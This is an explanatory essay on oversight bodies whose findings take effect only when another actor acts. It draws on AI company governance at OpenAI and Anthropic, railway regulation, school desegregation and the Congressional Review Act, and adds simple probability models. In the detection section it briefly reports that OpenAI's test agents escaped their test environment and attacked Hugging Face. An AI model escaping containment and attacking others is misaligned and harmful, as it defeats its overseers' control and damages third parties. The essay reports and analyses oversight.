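# Oversight bodies whose powers depend on another actor's willingness to use them

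## What it means for an oversight body to depend on another actor

An oversight body examines the decisions of a company, a public agency or an official and judges whether they should stand. Audit offices, inspectorates, ombudsmen, ethics committees and some boards of trustees do this work. A few can themselves stop what they object to, as when a health inspector immediately closes a restaurant kitchen. Many can only reach a conclusion, and the activity continues until a court, a minister, a board of directors or a prosecutor acts. Several bodies that oversee companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) depend on someone else in this way.

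The reviewer is the body that examines a decision and may find that someone should halt, change or revoke it. The reviewed party is the company, agency or person whose decision is under review. The executor is a separate actor who must act before the reviewer's finding has any effect. A dependent power is a formal power that has no effect until the executor acts. A halt here means an order or request to stop, delay or withdraw an activity, such as the release of an AI model.

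Political scientists have studied much of this as accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum and the actor correspond roughly to the reviewer and the reviewed party. The definition leaves open who imposes the consequences. When the reviewer's power is dependent, someone other than the forum imposes them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* splits the relationship into answering, debating and enforcing, and holds that these can vary independently. A reviewer can therefore receive full explanations and question them closely even when nobody enforces anything.

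### From detection to compliance

Five things must happen before a review stops a harmful activity. The reviewer must detect the problem, find that the activity should halt, and issue an order or request. The executor must then give it force, and the reviewed party must comply.

Detection often fails because the reviewed party holds the evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he alleges that the company replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI responds that it published a detailed technical report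 and commissioned an independent one. Reviewers also learn of problems from employees. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote a letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argue that their abrupt firing has made former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns. The dismissal is disputed and this is one side's account, but such fear would weaken any reviewer that relies on insiders.

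A reviewer with good evidence may still not be free to publish its findings. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the terms under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would at least know where information is missing.

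After making a finding, an oversight body demands that someone act on it, and such demands vary in force. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6. Such a request is not binding. It works if the recipient agrees with it or fears what the government might do next.

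At the execution stage, much depends on the default, which is what happens if the executor does nothing. Under an ordinary dependent power, the activity continues, so an executor who is busy, timid or divided produces the same result as one who has considered the finding and rejected it. Under a reversed default, the finding takes effect unless the executor acts to block it. Rule-makers can also make inaction harder by writing in a trigger, a measurable condition that obliges the executor to take a specified step, or by naming a second enforcer, who may enforce the finding if the executor does not.

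Even a binding order can fail to cover part of the activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's lifecycle into research, deployment to the company's own employees, and deployment to outside users. A company could follow the wording of a ban on public release and still use the model internally. Whether that counts as compliance depends on which risk the reviewer meant to address, so the company and the reviewer may disagree if the order is unclear about internal use.

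Since every step presupposes the one before, the chance that a harmful activity stops is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stop) = P(detection) × P(finding, given detection) × P(order, given a finding) × P(execution, given an order) × P(compliance, given execution)

Suppose each factor is 0.8, so that the product is about 0.33. A perfectly reliable executor would raise it only to 0.41, while one who acts on a tenth of orders would lower it to 0.04. Oversight can therefore fail because the executor rarely acts or because the reviewer sees little, even if the other performs well. The factors also influence one another. A reviewer who expects the executor to ignore an order has less reason to investigate, so an unwilling executor can also lower the figures for detection and finding.

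### Forms of dependence

Dependent powers differ in who the executor is and in how freely that actor may reconsider the reviewer's judgement.

- Advice: the reviewer gives an opinion, and the reviewed party decides what to do about it. Apollo's reports on OpenAI are an example.
- Referral to a prosecutor or regulator: the reviewer passes on a file, and the recipient decides whether to open a case. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American federal agencies, report suspected crimes to the Department of Justice, whose prosecutors choose whether to bring charges.
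- An order that needs a court: the reviewer concludes that someone has broken the law, but only a judge can compel a remedy. The first federal railway commission in the United States had to go to court to enforce its orders. Bonta, similarly, had to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported.
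- An approval right that rests on a contract: an approval right is a rule that an action may not go ahead without the reviewer's consent. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement once needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or a single director whom preferred shareholders elected, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.
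- A power to appoint or remove directors: the reviewer chooses the people who decide, and they then decide. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A power that others can amend away: the reviewer may act today, but someone else can change the rules that allow it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as letting the company's founders and employees together overrule the trust.

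A prosecutor may decline a referral for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a full docket or a higher standard of proof. A judge has to rule on a case that is properly before the court, but the ruling may come years later and on narrower grounds than the reviewer intended. An approval right favours the reviewer by default, because the company may not proceed without the reviewer's consent. If the right is contractual and the company proceeds anyway, however, the holder usually has to sue for breach, so enforcement again depends on a court. The parties can also renegotiate the contract.

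Directors are a less obvious kind of executor. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive itself and can only elect directors who might. Those directors are not the trust's delegates, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A director the trust elected could weigh these in good faith and still vote against what the trustees would have wanted.

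If others can amend away an oversight body's power, the body depends on them not to act, which is the reverse of the usual problem. In Anthropic's case the evidence on this is incomplete. The claim that founders and employees can overrule the trust is one commentator's reading of a long filing. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which quotes the filing, the company has provided for the possibility that the trust's special shares cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The agreement that governs the trust was not public in October 2026, according to loops, who could only presume that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. To judge how secure such a power is, outsiders need to see both the clause that grants it and the clause that lets others amend it.

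### Legal and practical dependence

In all of these forms the dependence is legal, because a rule requires another actor to take a step or allows another actor to take the power away. Dependence is practical when the reviewer may lawfully act alone but other people can undo the result. OpenAI's board needed nobody's consent to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But the board lacked the cooperation of the people without whom the company had little value. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, investors pressed for his return, and he had his job back within days. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* calls the episode a "temporary ouster".

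A reviewer can also be dependent in practice at an earlier stage, through the staff who prepare its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a company that employs its reviewer's experts can reassign them without changing the reviewer's mandate.

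An oversight body may also leave some of its own legal power unused. In October 2026, before the share offering, Anthropic's charter entitled its trust to elect four of seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant, as loops describes. The trust therefore lacked a majority among the six sitting directors. If they split evenly, the chief executive, himself a director, would break the tie.

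An oversight body can depend legally on another actor and still be very powerful in practice. Courts control neither police nor a treasury, and a judgment against a government takes effect only because officials carry it out. In settled constitutional systems, officials do this so regularly that few people think of judgments as advice. Assessing how much an oversight body's findings matter therefore requires knowing how the actor who must carry them out usually responds, and what consequences that actor would face for responding differently, as well as what the legal texts say.

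### Why anyone creates a dependent power

One reason legislators and founders keep choosing dependence despite these risks is political accountability. Halting a large programme or product hurts many people, and voters can remove a minister but not an inspector. Leaving the last step to someone who answers to the public gives those people somebody to blame. But the minister may also have promoted the programme, or may depend on the revenue it brings, and then has a motive not to act on the finding.

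A separate executor also catches some of a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer objects to 10% of harmless activities and 90% of harmful ones, and that an executor confirms 20% of the mistaken objections and 80% of the sound ones. Wrongful halts then fall from 10% to 2% of harmless activities, but correct halts also fall, from 90% to 72% of harmful ones. Whether the extra check is worthwhile depends on how common harmful activities are and which kind of mistake is worse. It may well be worthwhile for building permits, where owners can appeal and most damage can be repaired. It is much harder to justify where failing to halt an activity would cause irreversible harm.

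Sometimes the law leaves designers no choice but to make an oversight body depend on another actor. Many constitutions reserve certain acts, such as criminal punishment, to the courts, so a legislature that wants a specialist commission to police an industry may have to let judges issue the binding orders. Private founders face similar limits. Company law gives a corporation's board the power to manage it, so a trust that wants to influence a release decision will normally have to work through directors or a contract.

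Another reason to make an oversight body dependent is the wish to appear constrained. *The Self-Restraining State*, a collection of essays on new democracies, examines why governments should accept agencies of restraint and how those agencies can become credible. A government or company that submits to a reviewer may gain the trust of voters, lenders or customers. If it keeps the final step for itself or for a friendly executor, it gains some of that trust while giving up little freedom of action. Motive is hard to establish from the design, though, because a founder who sincerely fears a mistaken reviewer might write the same rule as one who wants a reviewer only for show. The founder's response to the first unwelcome finding is better evidence.

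### Reading a power that nobody has used

That evidence may never arrive, because many reviewers' powers go unused for years. The Independent reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. When no use of a power is visible, there are several possible explanations. The power may deter the company from proposing anything the reviewer would reject. The reviewer may know the power is empty and so never try to use it. Perhaps no serious case has come up. Or the reviewer may have used the power in private.

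Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the silence is so uninformative:

odds(effective : empty), after silence = odds before × P(silence, if effective) ÷ P(silence, if empty)

If an effective power would go unused in nine years out of ten because companies respect it, and an empty one would go unused just as often because reviewers have lost hope in it, the likelihood ratio is 1. An observer who starts out undecided about which kind of power it is will still be undecided after ten years of tracking how often it is used.

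Restraint by the reviewed party is not enough to show that the oversight body has power. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company may have applied only its own standard, anticipated an objection from its committee, or worried about regulators and customers after the summer's incidents. The outcome is the same in each case, but only an anticipated objection from the committee would be evidence of the committee's power.

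Distinguishing a deterrent from an empty power requires evidence other than the number of halts. Drafts and internal messages can show whether managers changed a plan because they expected the reviewer to object. Comparing the company's conduct before and after the reviewer gained the power, or while the reviewer lacked a quorum, can show whether the power changed anything. The most direct test is an open conflict, in which the reviewer objects to something the reviewed party badly wants and the executor has to choose between them.

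## Historical cases of public powers that waited for another body

Governments leave the fullest records of open conflict between a reviewer and the party it reviews, because courts publish their judgments and legislatures record their votes. In the United States, a railway commission waited nearly two decades for the courts. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, but Congress took ten years to use federal funding to support the ruling. Congress can seldom revoke a regulation until the presidency changes hands.

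### Railway rates and the courts

In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, a five-member body, to police railways that used their market power against small businesses and other customers. The Interstate Commerce Act required "reasonable and just" rates, banned pooling, in which rival companies divided traffic among themselves, and restricted charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. The commission could hear a complaint, condemn a rate and order the railway to stop charging it. No other federal agency resembled it at the time, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, and it later became the model for many.

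If a railway disobeyed an order, the Interstate Commerce Commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it. Judges treated the commission's findings as provisional evidence, which the railway could rebut with new material, so in practice they tried the facts again. Some railways withheld most of their evidence from the commission and then produced it in court. The Supreme Court criticised this tactic in 1896, in a case about freight rates to Social Circle, Georgia, but it did not limit lower courts to the evidence the commission had heard. A railway could keep charging the rate the commission had ruled against until a court decided the case, so it gained from delay even if it expected to lose.

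Railways won all but one of sixteen Supreme Court cases on the Interstate Commerce Commission's rate rulings, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. *Interstate Commerce Commission*, an entry in the legal database vLex, gives the same score but describes the cases as the commission's first sixteen lawsuits against railways. Both sources show that the railways usually won, though the exact count is less certain.

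Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 did much to weaken the Interstate Commerce Commission. According to an encyclopedia entry on them, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, the Interstate Commerce Act let the commission set aside an unreasonable rate but did not expressly empower it to revise one. The Court refused to read that power into the Act, so a railway could replace a rate the commission had set aside with another almost as high, and the customer had to complain again. The other decision weakened the restriction on short-haul charges. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the commission no longer had authority "to do anything of an effective character".

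The commission and the railway owners also contributed to the weak record, along with the judges. According to the University of Groningen account, the commission in its first years decided most cases for the railways, approved many exemptions from the short-haul rule and chose not to dictate detailed rates. Railway owners also exerted influence through political pressure and the choice of commissioners, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. The commission's leniency began before its worst defeats in court, so discouragement cannot fully explain it. Discouragement may explain more of the commission's later inactivity, since by the end of the 1890s it did little more than monitor statistics and require companies to give notice of their charges.

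President Theodore Roosevelt pressed Congress to strengthen the commission's powers in December 1905, and the Hepburn Act became law in June 1906. The commission could now prescribe a reasonable maximum rate after holding a hearing and condemning the existing one, as Gordon explains in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*. Its orders took effect without a court order, on a date it set at least thirty days ahead. The railway had to obey or contest the order in federal court itself, and appeals went directly to the Supreme Court, according to Citizendium's wiki article *Hepburn Act*.

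Before 1906, the commission had to win a case before a railway's rate changed. Congress reversed that default. A railway could then keep its old rate only by winning a case or persuading a judge to suspend the commission's order, so delay cost it money unless a court intervened. Negotiators later wrote the same device into trade and fiscal rules.

After the burden of suing moved to the railways, courts still had to decide how closely to review the commission's orders. Gordon notes that Congress had set no standard for a reasonable rate, which left the courts free to apply the rule of *Smyth v. Ames* (1898) that a railway had a right to a fair return on the value of its property. Judges could have used that rule to retry rate cases, but the Supreme Court largely declined to do so. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad* (1910), it held that judges should ask whether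 the commission had acted within its powers, not whether it had used them wisely. Two years later, in a case involving the Union Pacific, it treated the commission's findings of fact as final if substantial evidence supported them. Congress also expanded the commission's powers in 1910 by letting it suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated.

The commission therefore grew stronger for at least two reasons. Congress made its orders take effect even if nobody sued, and judges stopped retrying the facts in the cases that reached them. If judges had kept retrying the facts, railways would have lost the benefit of delay but might still have won most of their cases. Making a reviewer's findings take effect by default helps it much less if the body that can block them remains hostile.

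### School desegregation after Brown

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that laws separating Black and white pupils in public schools violated the Constitution. Seventeen Southern and border states had such laws. The Court could declare them void, but it had no staff to redraw school zones or reassign teachers. In 1955 it told federal district judges to supervise the change "with all deliberate speed" and set no deadline. Black parents then had to sue their own school board, often at risk to their jobs or safety, and the same board was supposed to carry out any order they won. When a board or a governor defied a judge, only the president had enough force to overcome the resistance.

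Many state politicians used the delay to obstruct the ruling. In *475 Legislative Actions Pertain to Race, Schools*, Flake (1964) counted about 475 acts and resolutions on school segregation and desegregation that legislatures in the seventeen states approved in ten years. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal fact-finding body, reported that quieter methods had replaced open violence by 1962. Officials used pupil placement laws to initially assign children by race, drew separate zones for Black and white schools, and allowed transfers on racial grounds. Only 44 districts began desegregating between 1959 and 1961, 13 of them under a federal court order, according to vLex's *Desegregation in the South*.

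*The Hollow Hope* (1991), by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, compiles yearly figures for the share of Black pupils in the eleven Southern states who attended school with any white pupils. The share stayed below 0.2% in every school year up to 1960–61. It was about 0.2% in 1961–62, 0.5% in 1962–63 and 1% in 1963–64. It then rose to about 2% in 1964–65, 6% in 1965–66 and 17% in 1966–67, and reached 32% in 1968–69 and 86% in 1970–71.

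The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported a figure of a little over 9% for 1963–64, which looks inconsistent with this series but covers all seventeen states. The difference comes from the border states, such as Maryland and Missouri. Another report by the Commission shows that 92.4% of school districts in the border states had desegregated to some degree by that year, against 19.7% in the eleven Southern states. The same judgment produced very different results depending on how local officials received it. The comparison is imperfect, because border states also had smaller Black populations and a different political history, but the difference is hard to explain by the wording of the judgment.

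In September 1957, President Eisenhower enforced a federal court's desegregation order in Little Rock, Arkansas. The court had approved the school board's plan to admit nine Black pupils to Central High School, but Governor Orval Faubus posted the state's National Guard at the school to keep them out. Eisenhower sent paratroopers of the 101st Airborne Division and took the Guard under federal command, and the pupils attended classes under military escort. The next year Faubus closed the city's public high schools. Troops had enforced one order at one school for one year, and no president was likely to repeat that in the thousands of other districts, so school boards elsewhere could reasonably expect to avoid such enforcement.

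Congress created a sanction that was easier to apply when it passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which barred federal money from programmes that discriminated by race. The Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 strengthened that sanction by offering school districts large grants under Title I. Federal education officials could now threaten a district's budget without first winning a lawsuit against it. They became a second enforcer of the principle in *Brown* and issued written guidelines on how much desegregation they expected.

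Many things changed in those years, so a rise after 1964 does not by itself prove that the funding threat worked. The same Civil Rights Act made lawsuits more likely, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave Black citizens more political weight. The economists Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009), in *Paying for Progress*, found a way to isolate the money. The Title I formula in its early years was, in simplified form:

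grant per pupil = share of pupils who are poor × ½ × the state's average spending per pupil

In an invented example, two states spend $300 and $500 per pupil, and each has a poor district, where 40% of pupils are poor, and a richer one, where 10% are. In the low-spending state the grants are $60 and $15, a gap of $45. In the high-spending state they are $100 and $25, a gap of $75. If the threat to funding mattered, the margin by which poor districts desegregated more than richer ones should have been wider in the high-spending state. This comparison removes the effects of poverty itself and of any state policy that affected all districts equally. It would mislead only if something else also widened the desegregation gap between poor and richer districts in high-spending states. The researchers judged this unlikely but could not rule it out.

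Cascio and colleagues applied this reasoning to Southern districts in the 1966–67 school year. For each additional $100 of potential grant per pupil, in 2007 dollars, the probability that a district had made only a token effort (fewer than 2% of Black pupils in desegregated schools) fell by more than 8 percentage points. The districts that responded mostly moved to between 2% and 6%, roughly the minimum needed to receive the grant. On average, a district would have needed about $1,200 per pupil to go beyond token desegregation, equal to 72% of typical Southern spending per pupil in the early 1960s. White school boards evidently valued segregation highly, and a small fine would have changed little.

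A state government could also try to offset the penalty. Governor George Wallace of Alabama pressed districts to defy the Civil Rights Act and offered them state money to replace the federal grants they lost. The estimates barely changed when the researchers left Alabama out, so his scheme does not explain the general result. But it shows that a financial sanction can fail if a sympathetic third party is able and willing to replace the lost money.

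Rosenberg argued from this history that courts can almost never produce significant social reform alone, because they depend on elected politicians for support. He allowed that they can contribute when others reward compliance or penalize refusal, or when officials who already want to comply use a court order as cover. In his account, *Brown* had almost no direct effect for a decade, and Congress and the executive branch deserve most of the credit for what followed. He also found little evidence that *Brown* had an indirect effect through press coverage, public opinion or the civil rights movement.

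His critics dispute that last step most. The historian David Garrow, in *Hopelessly Hollow History* (1994), replied that *Brown* had encouraged the Black activists in Montgomery, Alabama, who went on to organise the bus boycott of 1955–56. If so, the judgment helped build the movement that later pushed Congress to act. The political scientist Michael McCann argued more generally that litigation can help people organise and press their claims even when judges change little directly. On this view, the number of pupils in desegregated schools leaves out much of the Court's effect.

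The funding study supports part of each position. Little changed in the South while judges acted almost alone, as Rosenberg says, and the risk of losing money did prompt districts to act in 1966. But Cascio and colleagues found no effect of the grants on whether large numbers of Black and white children shared classrooms. That came mainly after 1968, when the Supreme Court demanded plans that worked at once, and about half of Southern districts eventually came under court order. Districts with more money at stake in 1966 were also less likely to be under court order through 1970, which left judges with fewer cases to supervise. The federal guidelines also helped the courts take a stronger role, according to the study. The study measures only the extra effect of larger grants in one year, so it cannot settle how much the whole programme achieved. It also cannot test Garrow's claim, because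 nobody can observe what Congress would have done in 1964 without *Brown*.

### The Congressional Review Act

Congress delegates the power to write regulations to federal agencies. It used to reserve a right to cancel some agency decisions by its own vote, but in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held this veto unconstitutional because it bypassed the president. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a substitute. A member of Congress may introduce a resolution of disapproval within 60 legislative days after an agency submits a rule, as The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) describes. Legislative days are roughly those on which Congress meets, so the period can last many months. If the Senate votes within its own 60-day limit, the resolution needs only a simple majority, whereas most bills effectively need 60 of 100 votes.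 A successful resolution cancels the rule and bars the agency from issuing a similar one unless Congress authorises it.

The president must sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Since the president also appoints the heads of most agencies, signing usually means rejecting the work of his own administration. A new president from the other party has no such reason to refuse when the rule is a predecessor's. A lookback provision gives Congress time to act on these rules. If a session ends before the 60 days have run out, a new period begins in the next session. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *After Midnight* finds that the procedure is most potent after a change of president.

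The table shows how many rules each president agreed to revoke. Brugger's *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026) gives the figures through the end of 2025. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* gives the vetoes, and Obama's five is its total of 17 minus the other presidents' vetoes. The only revocation of 2026 lifted a twenty-year ban on mineral leasing across about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota (White House, *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law*, 2026). It brings the current Congress's total to 23, which matches the count in the Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026).

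| President and period | Rules revoked | Resolutions vetoed, to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996–2001 | 0 | 0 |
| George W. Bush, 2001–2009 | 1 | 0 |
| Obama, 2009–2017 | 0 | 5 |
| Trump, 2017–2021 | 16 | 1 |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | 3 | 11 |
| Trump, January 2025 to October 2026 | 23 | 0 |

All 43 revocations came under presidents who had taken over from the other party and whose own party controlled both chambers at the start of the term. President Trump signed 39 of them. Barack Obama also followed a president of the other party, in 2009, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, but he signed none. Unified control after a transition puts in place the people who can carry out a revocation, but a majority in Congress still has to want to use the procedure.

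The lookback provision applies between any two sessions of Congress, and its use in 2026 shows that the calendar alone does not make the power effective. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), rules that the Trump administration submitted on or after 19 August 2025 came up for renewed review in 2026. Members could introduce resolutions against them until about late March, and the Senate's fast track ran until late May. The legal opportunity resembled the one that follows an election, but the president and both congressional majorities had not changed. Brugger reports that Senate Democrats forced votes on several Trump rules but had not passed any resolutions by February.

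Resolutions can fail before they reach the president. When the Federal Communications Commission withdrew its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, Democrats won a Senate vote to reverse the decision, but the Republican House did not take up the resolution and the withdrawal stood. Democrats kept introducing resolutions after they won the House in 2018, although a Republican Senate and president made success almost impossible. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, suggests that they valued the resolutions as a way to signal opposition. A dependent power can be politically useful even to a reviewer that cannot expect to stop the action it opposes, so a count of attempts would greatly overstate the power's effect on regulation.

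The power also grew beyond its earlier limits once it had a willing executor. In 2025 Republicans used the Act against federal waivers that let California set its own vehicle emission standards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, both said that the waivers were not rules under the Act. Congress went ahead anyway, since their opinions were only advice. The administration had helped by submitting Biden-era decisions to Congress as rules so that members could revoke them. Supporters told Brugger that this makes agencies answer to elected politicians for more of what they do. Opponents replied that almost any executive action could now count as a rule, which would let a simple majority make policy.

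The courts may still restore some of the old limits. In February 2026 Brugger thought judges were unlikely to reinstate the waivers. By December, however, a federal judge had blocked the administration from overturning similar ones, according to LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026). On 3 December the Senate nonetheless voted 51 to 46 to revoke approval of another California standard, on pollution from ships at berth, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026), a page based on the official roll call. The resolution then went to the president, and California was likely to sue if he signed it.

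Control of Congress will change in January 2027, while the president stays in office. Democrats have won 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. They will be able to pass resolutions against Trump's regulations, but he can veto them. If every seat is filled and every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives. If the pattern since 1996 holds, the next two years will bring many more votes and vetoes but few revocations.

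### What case histories leave out

Historians and political scientists return to these episodes because they were dramatic. The railways humiliated a new commission, soldiers escorted children to school, and Congress cancelled dozens of rules under a statute it had used only once in twenty years. Scholars have little reason to write about a dependent power that works quietly or has never been used.

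Studying only public confrontations that led to reform distorts the picture of how often dependent powers fail and recover. In a hypothetical group of 100 such powers, 70 work without publicity, 20 fail without publicity, and 10 fail in a public confrontation that leads to reform. A historian who studies only those 10 will find that every power failed at first and recovered once somebody changed the rules. In the whole group, 70 never failed, and 20 of the 30 that failed never recovered. No census of oversight bodies exists to supply real figures.

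Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, re-examined three well-regarded studies in comparative politics that were based on cases chosen by their outcomes. When she tested the same arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed each time. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated comparative case studies and found that rules for choosing cases differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid causal conclusions. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept that selection bias should worry even researchers who do not want to generalise, but they also find confusion in some of the criticism of case studies. A well-documented case can still establish the order of events and who blocked whom, but not the proportion of reviewers whose executor will fail to act.

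Within a single case, several causes usually change together. By 1910 the Interstate Commerce Commission had binding orders, stiffer penalties, more commissioners, a president's support and more deferential judges. The reversed default can explain all of its later success only if the other changes had no effect. The revocations of 2025 likewise followed both a change of president and a campaign to widen the meaning of "rule", and some of them would have been impossible under the older reading. School desegregation allows a sharper test of one cause because thousands of districts faced the same law with different sums at stake. There was only one federal railway commission, so its record cannot be compared with that of another that kept the 1887 rules.

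## Models of when the second actor will act

A model lets analysts vary one cause at a time, which is seldom possible with historical cases. In the model below, an executor has just received a halt request and considers only the personal downsides of each choice.

### The executor's choice

The executor halts the activity if

q(L + B) + A ≥ C

where

- q is the executor's belief, after the warning, that serious harm will follow if the activity continues
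- L is the executor's own loss from that harm, such as a lost election or a fall in the value of shares
- B is the added blame for having ignored a known warning, which arises only if the harm occurs
- A is the cost of refusing whatever happens later, such as a fine or a lost grant
- C is the cost of halting, such as lost revenue or angry supporters.

The left side is the expected loss from refusing. The model assumes that a halt prevents all of the harm and that the executor is not especially averse to very large losses.

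L covers only the executor's share of the damage. Suppose a disaster would cost society 200 and the executor 20, while halting would cost either of them 10. Society gains from a halt once the probability of disaster passes 5%, but an executor who faces no blame or penalty for refusing gains only once it passes 50%. Such an executor could be well informed and rational and still refuse many halts that would benefit the public.

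Under a reversed default, the executor lifts the halt only if

C − q(L + B) − A > D

where D is the cost of lifting: finding time on a crowded agenda, assembling a majority, or going to court, as railways had to do after the Hepburn Act. The larger D is, the more an executor must dislike the halt before doing anything about it.

### False alarms

How far a warning should raise q depends on how often the reviewer is wrong. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 activities, of which 50 are dangerous. It detects 80% of the dangerous ones and mistakenly objects to 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 40 sound warnings and 95 mistaken ones, so the chance that any given warning is sound is 40 ÷ 135, or about 0.30. With p for the share of activities that are dangerous, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

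q = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

An executor who assumes that a warning from this reviewer is mistaken will be right seven times out of ten. If the reviewer cuts its false-alarm rate to 2%, it issues 19 mistaken warnings, and q, the share of its warnings that are correct, rises to 40 ÷ 59, or about 0.68.

Better detection helps much less. Even if the reviewer caught all 50 dangerous activities, q would rise only to about 0.34, because most of its warnings would still be about harmless activities, which are far more numerous. Reviewing activities that are more likely to be dangerous helps more. If 20% of the activities under review were dangerous, the original reviewer's warnings would be sound about two-thirds of the time.

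### Which changes produce a halt

In this example, C = 10 and L = 20. If the finding is private and the executor can refuse without penalty, B and A are both zero. Publishing the finding adds blame of B = 8, and a small penalty for refusing adds A = 1. Under a reversed default, lifting the halt leaves the executor worse off by D = 2. The executor halts under the ordinary default if refusing would leave it worse off by at least 10. Under the reversed default, it leaves the halt in place if refusing would leave it worse off by at least 8, before counting D.

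| Conditions | Expected cost of refusing | Ordinary default | Reversed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private finding, 10% false alarms | 5.9 | Activity continues | Executor lifts the halt |
| Penalty added | 6.9 | Activity continues | Executor lifts the halt |
| Publication added | 8.3 | Activity continues | Halt stands |
| Publication and penalty added | 9.3 | Activity continues | Halt stands |
| Private finding, 2% false alarms | 13.6 | Executor halts | Halt stands |

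A reversed default is not enough on its own here, because the executor gains about 4 by lifting the halt and loses only 2 by doing so. Publication alone is not enough either. Combining the two is barely sufficient, since the executor then loses 8.3 by refusing, just above the threshold of 8. Better accuracy is sufficient without either change.

An accurate warning does not always lead to a halt, however. Suppose the executor will probably have left office before any harm appears, so that L is 10 instead of 20. Even with 2% false alarms, the executor then loses only 6.8 by refusing privately, and the activity continues under either default. A believable warning has little effect on an executor whom the danger would barely hurt. Publishing the finding and penalising refusal would raise the loss from refusing to 13.2, which is enough for a halt.

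By these numbers, a reviewer may also sometimes stop more harm by objecting less often. Suppose it demands stronger evidence before it objects, so that detection falls from 80% to 60% and false alarms fall from 10% to 2%. About 61% of its warnings are then correct, and the executor loses 12.2 by refusing one in private. The executor acts on all of them, which stops 30 of the 50 dangerous activities, whereas the more sensitive reviewer found 40 and stopped none. Acting on every warning also stops 19 harmless activities.

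### Chains and alternatives

Many arrangements depend on more than one actor. If three actors must all agree before a halt takes effect, and each agrees 70% of the time independently of the others, the halt takes effect about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If either of two such actors can enforce the halt alone, it fails only when both refuse, so it takes effect 91% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

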